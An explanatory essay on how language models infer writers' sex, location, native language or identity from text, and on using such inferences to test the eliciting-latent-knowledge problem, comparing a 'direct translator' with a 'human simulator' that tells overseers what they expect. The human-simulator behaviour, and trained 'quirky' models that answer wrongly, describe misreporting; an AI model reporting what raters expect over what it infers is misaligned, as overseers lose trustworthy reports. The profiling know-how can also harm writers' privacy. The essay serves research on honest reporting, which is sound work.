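# Language models inferring facts about authors that human readers cannot detect

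## The question and the two kinds of reporter

Author profiling means working out facts about a writer from the writing alone. Literary scholars and forensic linguists did it by hand, and later with word counts, long before chatbots existed. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also do it, although nobody designed them for it. A model can often infer the writer's sex, home country or schooling from a few paragraphs of ordinary prose that mention none of them, and it can sometimes name the writer.

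Suppose someone writes, "The robots were out again this morning, so it took me an hour to get to work." In South African English a robot is a traffic light, and a robot that is out has stopped working, so the writer probably lives in South Africa. Most English speakers would picture machines instead. Asked where the writer lives, they might guess San Francisco or another city where companies try out delivery robots, or they might decline to guess. A model trained on a large part of the public web can easily guess South Africa, because its training data contains many examples of this usage. Someone from Johannesburg could guess it just as easily, so what "human readers" can detect depends on which people you ask. This case is also simpler than most, because it depends on one word that anyone can look up.

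An author attribute is a fact about the person who wrote a text, such as age, sex, location, native language or name. The ground truth is the author's real attribute, which a researcher must learn from a source other than the text, such as a registration form. The human-predicted answer is what human readers would say the attribute is after reading the same text. For the message about robots, the attribute is location and the human-predicted answer might be "San Francisco", but there is no ground truth because the message has no author.

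One question is how far models exceed human readers on the same texts. Answering it requires both measurement and care in distinguishing claims. A model may be cheaper than a panel of readers, as accurate, or more accurate, and several well-known studies support only the weaker claims. The other question is whether the gap between model and reader, where one exists, can be used to test honest reporting. For example, a model may have in effect inferred that the writer is South African when the person asking expects to hear "San Francisco". The test would be whether the model reports what it inferred or gives the expected answer.

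### What a language model learns to do

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program feeds the network the beginning of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts all the values to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

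Nothing in that procedure mentions authors. It rewards whatever helps with the next token, and knowing who is writing helps.

Developers call the product of this stage a base model, and it continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions like those on an exam paper, depending on what kind of document the question resembles. To get a model that reliably answers questions, developers train the base model further, first on examples of good replies and then on people's ratings of its own replies. The result is a chat model. Training on ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper on the website of the research organisation LawZero, describes this method as rewarding outputs for their effects on the preferences of the people evaluating them. The paper argues for a rival design, so its emphasis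 is not neutral, but its description of the mechanism is fair because raters can reward only what looks good to them.

A chat model's answer about an author therefore depends on two kinds of training. Whatever the model can infer about the writer comes from training on text, but training on ratings also shapes which replies it gives. A rater who thinks the robots are machines may prefer the reply "San Francisco".

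### The vault and the diamond

The general form of this worry is called eliciting latent knowledge. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't follow the complicated sequences of actions the system uses to operate the machinery.

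The system's core is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people, or to a model trained on their judgments. But a video can look good even when the outcome is bad. Some sequence of actions might let a thief walk off with the diamond while a screen in front of the lens displays a picture of it, and people would approve that video.

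Yet to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor had to compute that the screen would go up, so the information people need is in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues propose getting this information by attaching a reporter, an added part that shares that computation and answers questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious training data for the reporter are scenes that people can judge with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault, tampering so clumsily that anyone can spot it, and people label the scenes. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly on these scenes will also answer correctly when a much stronger AI is in charge. The report's central point is that two quite different reporters would pass this training.

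To describe the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human judge both use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark which variables influence which. The predictor's variables may be strange to us. For instance, it might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for "where the diamond is". A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. In this example, it searches the predictor's points for the diamond and gives the location in human terms. It reports what is true according to the predictor, which the report describes as what the human "should believe". A human simulator takes only the predicted video and the actions from the predictor, applies the human's own reasoning to them, and reports what a person who saw that video "would believe".

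The table gives the answers of each to the question whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and props a crude photograph before the lens | A photograph with visible edges | No | No | No |
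| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless false picture | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training on confident and correct labels uses scenes like those in the top three rows. Both reporters match the labels there, so they have the same loss, and nothing in the data makes gradient descent favor either one. They give different answers in the bottom row, where the human is wrong, and such cases are the reason for training a reporter.

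The problem gets worse if the training data includes a scene like the one in the bottom row with its mistaken label. Training then penalizes the direct translator for answering "No" but not the human simulator, which repeats the mistake. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside for most of their report because careful labelling might bring the error rate close to zero, and the original difficulty would remain even then.

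### Attempts to tell them apart by argument

The labels don't distinguish the two reporters, but a penalty on some other property might. A human simulator has to model how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so penalising complexity should favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues reply that this mapping grows with the predictor. If the predictor tracks atoms or fields, translating "how many people are in the room" could take more machinery than imitating a person. Another idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on the last steps of the predictor's computation, where the video appears, because the truth about the diamond should come earlier. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The rigging settles what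 people will believe before the diamond's fate is settled, so the truth about the diamond may come later in the computation than what people will believe.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a contest for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* considers two worlds with identical camera views, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator must answer the same in both because it relies only on the view, so several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. ARC objected that a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible. ARC awarded 32 prizes but gave a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

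Christiano and colleagues also suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching the camera, and then supply the labels. This strategy is closely relevant to questions about authors because a writer, like the operator, knows facts that others have to guess, such as where he or she lives. Labels from someone who knows the answer penalise any reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that these labels don't penalise a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough onlooker, one who checks every trick a human operator could have thought of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

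All of these counterexamples are possible failures, and the 2021 report doesn't claim that they are likely. It seeks a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the contest says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The report also leaves open what training would actually produce, saying only that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find.

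### Why a present-day case is wanted

An experiment could settle that for a particular model and training method if it includes cases like the bottom row of the table, where the experimenter knows the truth, the model in some sense has that information too, and the human judges get it wrong. If the model has no information that its judges lack, there are no such cases. Its two possible reporters would give the same answer to every question, so testing could not tell them apart. The model's own mistakes are a poor substitute. A model that can predict that its judges will answer correctly already has the correct answer, so it is hard to see how it could be wrong about the fact and right about the judges.

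Christiano and colleagues took roughly this view of the models of their day. They say one advantage of working on paper is that it can reach problems "hard to test empirically with modern ML because models are too weak". They also worry that there may be little time between when such experiments become straightforward and when people urgently need the results. They do not claim that no experiment was possible in 2021. They say that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly tried, and they expect empirical work to follow once a method holds up in simple cases. Writing a year before ChatGPT, they already describe the problem in the form that matters for author questions. They write that as language models reach and pass human ability, it will become less and less clear whether the models' words express their own beliefs or predict what a human would say.

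Researchers who wanted to experiment anyway have had to create the disagreement themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In one of their twelve datasets, the model judges whether a sum is correct, and under "Bob" it learns to accept the sum whose first digit is one too high. They fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activations, using only the "Alice" prompts, and tested them on the "Bob" prompts. The best classifier recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. The result shows that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. But the experimenters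 wrote the rules that produced the wrong answers, and no person holds the belief that "Bob" expresses, so the result leaves open whether training on real people's judgments produces a human simulator.

Mallen and colleagues took this approach because they considered it impractical to run experiments in fields where human experts actually struggle, as there would be "no source of ground truth" to measure progress against. This is reasonable for most hard questions, since if experts can't tell whether a proof is valid or a plan is safe, the experimenter usually can't either.

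Author attributes look like an exception. A reader may have no idea where a writer grew up, even though a registration form records it. The 2021 report restricts itself to questions about something definite in the world that a person can understand once told, and questions about author attributes are of this kind. The report's informal test for whether a model "knows" a fact also applies naturally here. The test is whether some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and lowers the loss by doing so. A feature that tracks whether a writer is South African, and thereby helps the model predict the writer's next words, would qualify.

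The vault is an imperfect comparison because the danger there comes from an AI whose plans deceive the camera, whereas nobody has tampered with a message about traffic lights and the reader only lacks a piece of vocabulary. The models also don't strictly need to be more accurate than readers overall. It would be enough for a model to be right on a good number of texts where readers are wrong, and a model no more accurate than people could do that if it made its mistakes on different texts. Someone still has to show that the model's correct answers on those texts are inferences about the author and not lucky guesses, which depends on how a system trained only to predict words comes to hold information about the person writing them.

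## How predicting text leads a model to infer its author

### A weighted sum over possible authors

After "On the way home I stopped to fill the car up with", a British writer will probably write "petrol" and an American "gas". A model that can't infer which of them is writing has to split its probability between the two words, so some of it goes to the wrong word whichever one comes next.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a British writer uses "petrol" here 90% of the time and "gas" 2% of the time, that an American does the reverse, and that everyone is one or the other. The probability of the next word is then its probability for each kind of writer, weighted by how likely that kind of writer is:

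P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next | a, text)

The vertical bar means "given", a stands for a possible author or type of author, and Σₐ means adding up over all of them. With equal weights, the probability of "petrol" is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46. If earlier sentences contain "colour" and "fortnight", the weight on a British writer might rise to 95%, which raises the probability of "petrol" to 0.856. If the next word is "petrol", the loss is then 0.16 instead of 0.78.

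Confidence lowers the loss only when the text justifies it. If the writer is American and writes "gas", a model that put 95% on the writer being British gave that word a probability of only 0.064, for a loss of 2.75. Averaged over many texts, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so 95% is the best value if British people wrote 95% of the texts that look like this one. Training therefore pushes P(a | text) to be exactly as sharp as the evidence allows.

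The benefit of updating the weights grows with the length of the text. A model that kept even weights throughout would incur extra loss at every word on which the two kinds of writer differ. With updating, the model's total loss over the whole text, however long, is at most 0.69 higher than if it had been given the nationality at the start. This is because the weighted sum gives the full text at least half the probability that the correct kind of writer gives it, and −ln(1/2) is 0.69.

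Sometimes the next word is itself an attribute of the author. To predict what follows "I've lived all my life in", the model has to guess a place. If the next word is "Melbourne", the loss is 3.9 when the model gives it a probability of 0.02 and 0.5 when the model gives it 0.6. Sentences like this probably also teach the model to connect what it has inferred about a writer with the words for places, jobs and ages, which it needs to answer questions about the writer.

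The formula supports the claim that information about the author helps predict the next token wherever different authors would continue the text differently. Some users of these models call the ability to infer such information "truesight". The essay *Truesight* gives much the same explanation, but also claims that who is writing is the strongest predictor of the next token. That is an overstatement, since the writer's identity hardly matters for predicting what follows "the United States of".

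### How weak cues add up

In the invented example, "petrol" favours a British writer by 45 to 1. Most evidence about an author is far weaker and is useful only when many pieces are combined.

By Bayes' rule, the final odds equal the starting odds multiplied by a ratio for each cue, which is how much more probable the cue is under one answer than under the other. Suppose the question is whether a man or a woman wrote a text, the starting odds are even, and each cue favours one answer by a ratio of 1.05. A single cue moves the probability of that answer from 50% to 51.2%. If the cues are independent and 100 more of them favour "woman" than "man", the odds of "woman" become 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 to 1, a probability of 99.2%.

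A net surplus of 100 is hard to reach, however, because cues this weak point the wrong way nearly as often as the right way. If they are equally strong in both directions, 51.2% of them point the right way, so a surplus of 100 takes about 4,100 cues on average. A long essay may contain that many, if every word choice and comma counts. A short message contains too few, so the answer usually depends on one or two strong cues, such as "petrol", which is as strong as 78 of the weak ones.

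Real cues also overlap. A British spell-checker produces "colour", "centre" and "organise" together, so once one has appeared, the other two add little. Suppose the 100 surplus cues come in groups of five that each repeat one piece of information. Then they count as only 20 cues, and the odds are 2.7 to 1. The starting odds also matter. If a group makes up 1% of writers, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and even 100 independent cues barely make it more likely than not that the writer belongs to it.

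| Net surplus of 100 cues at 1.05 | Starting odds | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 to 1 | 131 to 1 | 99.2% |
| Groups of five that repeat each other | 1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| All independent | 1 to 99 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| Groups of five that repeat each other | 1 to 99 | 1 to 37 | 2.6% |

A model that treated overlapping cues as independent would be overconfident, which would increase its loss, so training should lead it to discount them. Models' responses to examples show some sign of this discount. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of some personality, such as a narcissist's, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. Their equation for predicting this probability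 adds the logarithm of the starting odds to a term for the evidence, which grows more slowly than the number of examples. Its predictions had a 0.98 correlation with the model's probabilities on held-out data. A discount for overlap would produce this slower growth, but the fit doesn't show that overlap is the cause. The model was also adopting the personality itself, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how models infer facts about human authors.

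### Cues a reader could check and cues a reader could not

Some cues are facts that anyone can look up. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a study of Reddit users, gives the example of a commuter who complains about an intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, citing the hook turn, a right turn that drivers there make from the left-hand lane to keep out of the way of trams. A reader in Ohio may never have heard of a hook turn but can confirm the answer with a search, so the model's only advantage is that it doesn't have to look anything up. The South African "robots" are a cue of the same kind.

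Other cues come from what a writer mentions and what they leave unexplained. Someone who mentions a hot beach at Christmas as if it were nothing unusual probably lives in the southern hemisphere. Someone who weighs up a job offer and starts with the health insurance is probably American, because in the United States insurance often comes with the job. A reader who is shown these details can see what they suggest about the writer, but will find it much harder to judge how strongly they suggest it. To know whether the insurance remark raises the odds that the writer is American by a factor of 2 or 20, the reader would need to know how much more often Americans write such things than people in other countries do.

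Writers also differ slightly, mostly without noticing, in their use of function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "which"), punctuation and sentence rhythm. A reader can confirm by counting that a text uses "the" 52 times per thousand words where another group of writers averages 58. But the count means nothing without figures for many other writers, and no reader could mentally combine a hundred such ratios while allowing for overlap. Stylometry, the study of authors through measurable writing habits, uses computer programs to do this. These inferences can therefore be checked with statistics or against the ground truth, but not by a person's judgment of the text.

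This affects which texts could distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Once someone explains the hook turn to the human judge, the simulator predicts that the judge will say "Melbourne", so both reporters give that answer. Even without the explanation, a reporter that imitates a reader who looks up every odd phrase would get it right. No explanation of comma placement would convince a judge in the same way, so the two reporters should keep disagreeing for longer when the evidence is stylistic.

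*Truesight* proposes testing a model on altered copies of the same text to find out which cues it uses. One copy would mask the names of people, places and organisations, another would paraphrase the text to keep the meaning but change the style, and another might keep little besides the function words. If the model is still accurate on the last copy, it can infer the attribute from style. Masking names alone would not show this, because content clues that are not names, such as "hook turn", would remain. The essay describes a benchmark that nobody had yet built and calls most of the existing evidence for truesight anecdotal.

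### Evidence from artificial processes

The weighted sum describes an ideal predictor, which a trained network may or may not resemble. Researchers have mostly studied whether networks resemble it by using artificial sequences, because they can calculate the ideal predictions for those.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use the same weighted sum in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, with "concept" in place of "author". In their setting, one hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, governs a whole document. They prove that if the concepts differ enough, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as the prompt gains examples, for the same reason that weak cues add up. The proof assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly. They also trained small networks on artificial documents. These networks learned from examples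 in a prompt, and the hidden concepts in the training data were crucial for this.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) examined a network's internal activations in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated sequences with hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called the belief state, and each new symbol updates it by Bayes' rule, just as each cue in a text updates the probabilities of its possible authors.

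One of their machines has three hidden states, so a belief state is three probabilities that sum to 1, which correspond to a point in a triangle. The points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, the "belief state geometry" of the title. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, only to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear map from its internal activations to the ideal observer's beliefs, and the map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure hadn't created the fractal.

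Another of their machines has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched differences in the next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The network was keeping information that was useful only for later predictions. A writer's home country is often this kind of information, because it may not help predict the next word until three sentences later.

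These machines are far simpler than people, with three to five hidden states and an alphabet of two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues suggest that one could treat each user as a separate component of the process, which the model has to identify from context, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test whether the network performs Bayesian updating or reaches similar beliefs some other way.

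Later work removes some of these limits. An author has many attributes, and a joint belief over all combinations of them would be enormous. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into one stream of symbols. A joint belief would have needed 242 dimensions, but the trained network used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. These sequences were still artificial, but if the same happens with people, a model might represent a writer's age separately from their region.

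In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary prose. While a language model wrote the text, Jerpelea nudged its internal activations in one of eight directions, switching about every 20 tokens. Each token carried about 0.05 to 0.1 nats (natural-log units) of evidence about the current direction, roughly as much as one or two surplus cues at 1.05. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text held enough information to identify the direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model. An author's attributes should in one respect be easier to infer, because they stay the same throughout the text and evidence can keep accumulating. But one person ran this experiment on one small model, and the hidden variable was added to the text rather than being a fact about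 a writer.

### Whether correlations would be enough

The arithmetic can be correct even if a model doesn't represent authors. "Colour" makes "petrol" more likely, and a model could learn that link directly, without a variable for the writer's nationality. The formula can't show whether the model has such a variable, because it holds for any variable, including the writer's shoe size. Similarly, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any sequence from two sources can be described as the behaviour of two interacting agents, so the fact that the description fits is no evidence that a network uses it.

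The usual reply is that a summary requires fewer links. If 1,000 cues each bear on 1,000 later word choices, connecting them directly takes a million links, while connecting them through a single summary takes 2,000. This makes a summary likely in a network with limited capacity, but it doesn't prove that there is one. Good predictions don't prove it either. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly available language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. For most of the hidden Markov models, the language model they discuss most predicted about as accurately as a rule that looks only at the last few letters.

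Interventions provide better evidence. In the same experiments, Balcells and colleagues read the belief state from the activations with a linear map (best R² values from 0.83 to 0.99). When they replaced it with the belief that a different string would have produced, the predictions shifted to match. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced a small transformer's belief about one agent while leaving its belief about the other unchanged, which closed about 98% of the gap to the ideal prediction for the altered belief. Balcells and colleagues caution that a linear map can find structure that isn't there, and that their interventions may work partly by changing the next-letter prediction directly.

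If a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) could predict an author's nationality, that would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Stronger evidence would be a probe trained on texts with cues like "hook turn" that also works on texts where the only clues are punctuation and function words. That would mean very different cues affect the same internal variable. Changing that variable without changing the text should then alter many unrelated choices together, such as whether the model writes "petrol", how it orders the day and month in dates, and which city it names after "I've lived all my life in". If only the spelling changed, the sceptic would be right that this model tracks features of the text rather than its author.

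Even a variable that passed these tests might describe the text rather than the person. If an American writes for a London newspaper, an editor will change the spelling to British. A variable for British prose would have about the same value for that article as for any other in the paper, while a variable for the writer's nationality should move towards "American" as other cues accumulate. Researchers could tell which of the two the model has learned by testing it on articles like this by writers whose nationality is on record.

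## What human readers get right and wrong about authors

### Four meanings of "cannot detect"

The claim that a model infers things human readers cannot detect can mean four things, depending on who the readers are and how much help they have.

| Who fails | A cue that would defeat them | What their failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained reader in a hurry | "Robots" for traffic lights | The model beats ordinary readers |
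| An expert working from memory | "Hook turn", for a linguist who has never been to Melbourne | The model beats specialists who can't look things up |
| An expert with unlimited time and search | Every fortieth letter spells out the writer's home town | The model finds what people can't find |
| A reader who knows what the cue is | "The" 52 times per thousand words instead of 58 | People can't check the model's answer by reading |

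Finding a cue and checking it are separate skills. The pattern of letters is contrived, but it shows that every expert can miss a cue that would convince anyone once it was pointed out. The rate of "the", by contrast, convinces nobody even when it is pointed out.

To show that a model's inference is superhuman, a study must show that experts fail at the same task even with enough time and a search engine. Otherwise, the model may only be saving people a search. To show that people can't supervise the model's answers, a study must also show that readers still fail once they know the cue. Most human baselines are far weaker than this. *Truesight*, for example, proposes a benchmark that would compare models with recruited annotators working under time limits, so a higher score for the model would show only that it does better than readers with limited time.

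Some studies have no human baseline. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to match written answers to their authors' ages. The paper acknowledges that, without human raters, its results don't show how much of the models' error is due to the task being hard for any judge.

### Sex and age from tweets

Two large experiments tested untrained readers who worked quickly. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) analysed an online game in which players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user and guessed the user's sex and age. Names in the tweets were replaced with similar ones. The game covered 200 users and produced 41,989 usable guesses, about 210 per user. Players took 46 seconds per guess on average. The ground truth came from annotators who had looked through each user's profile and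 other social media accounts. Their labels are less reliable than a registration form but drew on far more information than the players saw.

Players who made at least seven guesses identified a user's sex correctly 71% of the time on average, and the majority vote was correct for 84% of users. These players' age guesses were off by 5.8 years on average, and the average of all the guesses for a user was off by 4.8 years.

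Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid American crowd workers two cents for each guess at a Twitter user's sex or age. Nine workers each read 20 tweets by the same user. For sex, a single worker was right 75.7% of the time and the majority of nine 85.8% (2,607 users). For age, a single guess was off by an average of 7.3 years and the average of nine guesses by 6.1 (826 users). Guessing the group's average age for every user would have been off by 8.6 years, so individual readers learned only a little about age from the tweets.

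A model that was right about sex for 80% of Flekova's users would be more accurate than the typical reader but less accurate than a vote of nine readers. Whether it counts as "more accurate than people" therefore depends on whether it is compared with one reader or a group.

### Readers with relevant training

Guessing a writer's native language from text in a second language is a better test of expertise, because some people teach or study such writers for a living. In *Oracle and Human Baselines for Native Language Identification*, Malmasi, Tetreault and Dras (2015) gave ten professors and researchers 30 English essays by native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi or Spanish. The experts averaged 37.3% accuracy, where chance is 20%, and the best reached 53.3%. The most popular answer among the ten was right for 56.7% of the essays. However, Malmasi and colleagues picked 15 essays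 that most computer systems had classified correctly and 15 that those systems had trouble with, so the scores don't show how the experts would do on a random sample.

Di Nuovo, Corino and Bosco (2020), in *How good are humans at Native Language Identification?*, ran a similar test in Italian. Their 25 readers were native Italian speakers, typically with a master's degree in linguistics or foreign languages. They read 48 short texts and guessed whether each writer's native language was English, French, German or Spanish. On average they got about 42% right, where chance is 25%, and individual scores ranged from 20.8% to 54.2%. Neither teaching experience nor knowing all four languages made a clear difference.

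Experts do much better when asked only whether a writer shares their native language. In experiments by Jarvis and colleagues (2019), summarised by Di Nuovo and colleagues, Finnish and Spanish speakers judged English texts this way. The best Finnish readers scored above 80% and the best Spanish readers above 90%. These scores aren't comparable with the others, since a yes-or-no question is easier than a choice among four or five languages. But they suggest that a fair panel of experts would include a native speaker of every candidate language, and neither of the other two studies had such a panel.

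In another recent study, *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave 20 graduate researchers in machine learning the titles and abstracts of five papers each and asked them to rank five possible authors for each paper. The readers ranked the true author first 11% of the time and last 39% of the time, where random ranking would give 20% for each. Something in the names or the abstracts seems to have misled them, perhaps because they favoured names they recognised. Gloire and Mitra concede that senior scholars, who know the field's researchers better, might narrow the gap with language models.

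The choice of reader matters most clearly in a related task, telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles, half of them AI-written. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The five who often used them for writing did far better without any training or feedback from the researchers, and their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300.

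If Russell and colleagues had hired only the first four readers, they would have had good evidence that people in general cannot recognise AI-written text, which is false. Earlier work had pointed to the same conclusion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50–52% of the time about AI-written self-presentations, and training that raised accuracy only to about 55%. Russell's experienced readers could describe their cues, such as a fondness for "crucial" and "vibrant" or a vaguely optimistic ending, so people can learn to see at least some of the evidence, even though the training result seems to show readers failing after the cues are pointed out. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares the experienced readers' success with a Japanese web survey whose participants recognised human-written text only 31.5% of the time, and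 concludes that human accuracy depends strongly on the conditions of the experiment.

### Random error and shared error

Readers sometimes guess no better than chance and sometimes mostly agree on the wrong answer, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error they made. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of each. When a 40-year-old woman joked that she had fallen flat on her face and so had the cabinet, 46% of 200 guesses were "female", which is close to chance. When a 16-year-old boy posted hearts and "loveyou", 77% of 181 players guessed that he was a girl or woman.

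The guesses about the woman show random error. Her tweets contained few clues, so readers' answers varied, and readers in this position can often tell that they are unsure. The guesses about the boy show shared error, in which most readers apply the same stereotype and reach the same wrong answer, often with confidence. Nguyen and colleagues note that he talked mostly with female friends and may have picked up their style. They would also object to calling the guesses simply a mistake, because they see language as expressing a social identity and not biological sex. The players may have read his style correctly, but their answers in the game were still wrong.

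Di Nuovo and colleagues found that when readers guessed the native language of people writing in Italian, their votes on some texts scattered over two or three languages, while on others more than half of the readers agreed on the same wrong one. A typical cause of error was a word from another language the writer had learned, such as *basura*, Spanish for "garbage", in a text by a native speaker of English. The texts often also contained traces of the true native language, but readers overlooked them or gave them less weight. When 11 of the readers went back to the 24 hardest texts and divided 100% among the four possible languages, some put 99% on a wrong answer.

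When readers decide independently between two possible answers and the majority wins, pooling their answers reduces random error but makes shared error worse.

| Each reader's chance of being right | 1 reader | 3 readers | 5 readers | 9 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the text gives no useful evidence) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% (weak evidence, random error) | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 20% (shared stereotype, misleading here) | 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
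| 85% on 86 texts in 100, 20% on the other 14 | 76% | 82% | 85% | 86% |

When readers have weak evidence, pooling their answers cancels out some of their mistakes and makes the majority more accurate. With 101 such readers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. When a stereotype misleads most readers, they outvote anyone who resists it, and adding more readers makes a wrong majority more likely. Pooling also doesn't help when readers are purely guessing, because their answers contain no evidence.

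The last row comes close to what Flekova and colleagues observed. In their data, accuracy rose sharply from one vote to three, less from three to five and hardly at all after that, ending at 85.8%. If each reader had an independent 75.7% chance of being right about every user, the majority of nine votes would have been right 95.6% of the time. Random error alone is an even weaker explanation for the game's results. With about 210 independent guesses per user at 71% accuracy, the majority would almost never be wrong, but it misjudged 32 of the 200 users. Readers were probably split almost evenly on some of these, as they were on the 40-year-old woman, and other mixtures of easy and hard texts would fit the totals too. Still, a sizeable part of the error must come from readers making the same mistakes.

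Readers also make shared mistakes about age. Averaging nine independent guesses that are as often too high as too low should cut the typical error to about a third, from 7.3 years to 2.4, but averaging readers' guesses cut it only to 6.1. In both studies readers guessed older users too young, and averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people between about 30 and 55 write the most standard language because of pressure to conform at work, so their writing shows fewer signs of their age.

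Most of the stereotypes behind these errors were true but overused. Men in Flekova's sample posted more about sport, politics and technology, and women expressed more joy, but readers treated these cues as stronger evidence of gender than they were. A few cues were nearly worthless. For example, readers took angry tweets as a sign of youth, although anger had almost no relation to age. In the weighted sum over possible authors, readers usually knew whether a cue raised or lowered the odds but got the size of its ratio wrong.

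A simple word-counting program made different mistakes from the human readers. It correctly identified the sex of 82.9% of the same users, slightly fewer than the readers' majority vote did, and it disagreed with that vote on 13.6% of them. Since there were only two possible answers, one was right whenever they disagreed, so the program was right and the vote was wrong for about 5% of users.

### Whether readers know when they are wrong

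Readers' confidence is only a rough guide to whether their guesses about an author are right. Flekova's readers rated their confidence at 3.47 out of 5 on average when they were right about an author's sex and 2.84 when they were wrong. Russell's four inexperienced readers were much worse at judging their own accuracy. They were close to chance at telling AI text from human text, but their average confidence was still 4.03. They mistook any unusual word or neutral tone for a sign of AI, and correct grammar for a sign of a human.

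People also misjudge what a text reveals. *Beyond PII* (2025) showed participants short texts and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each. They were reasonably good at spotting when a text revealed location or relationship status, but they missed most of the texts that revealed an occupation and often thought a model could infer more than it could. They didn't have to guess the attributes, so the study measures only their sense of how revealing a text is.

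Collecting many independent answers to each text and checking whether they agree is a safer way to identify errors that readers share, because one confident reader may just have an unusual habit. One of Russell's five experienced readers detected only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro model, and none of another 30 that the model wrote in a style meant to pass as human. The other four outvoted that reader, and the group missed only one of the 60 articles.

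Readers' errors are useful for testing honest reporting when most readers make the same one. If most readers would guess "female" for a 16-year-old boy, a human simulator can copy that wrong answer. When readers' guesses vary, it has no definite wrong answer to give and could at best report that people would be unsure.

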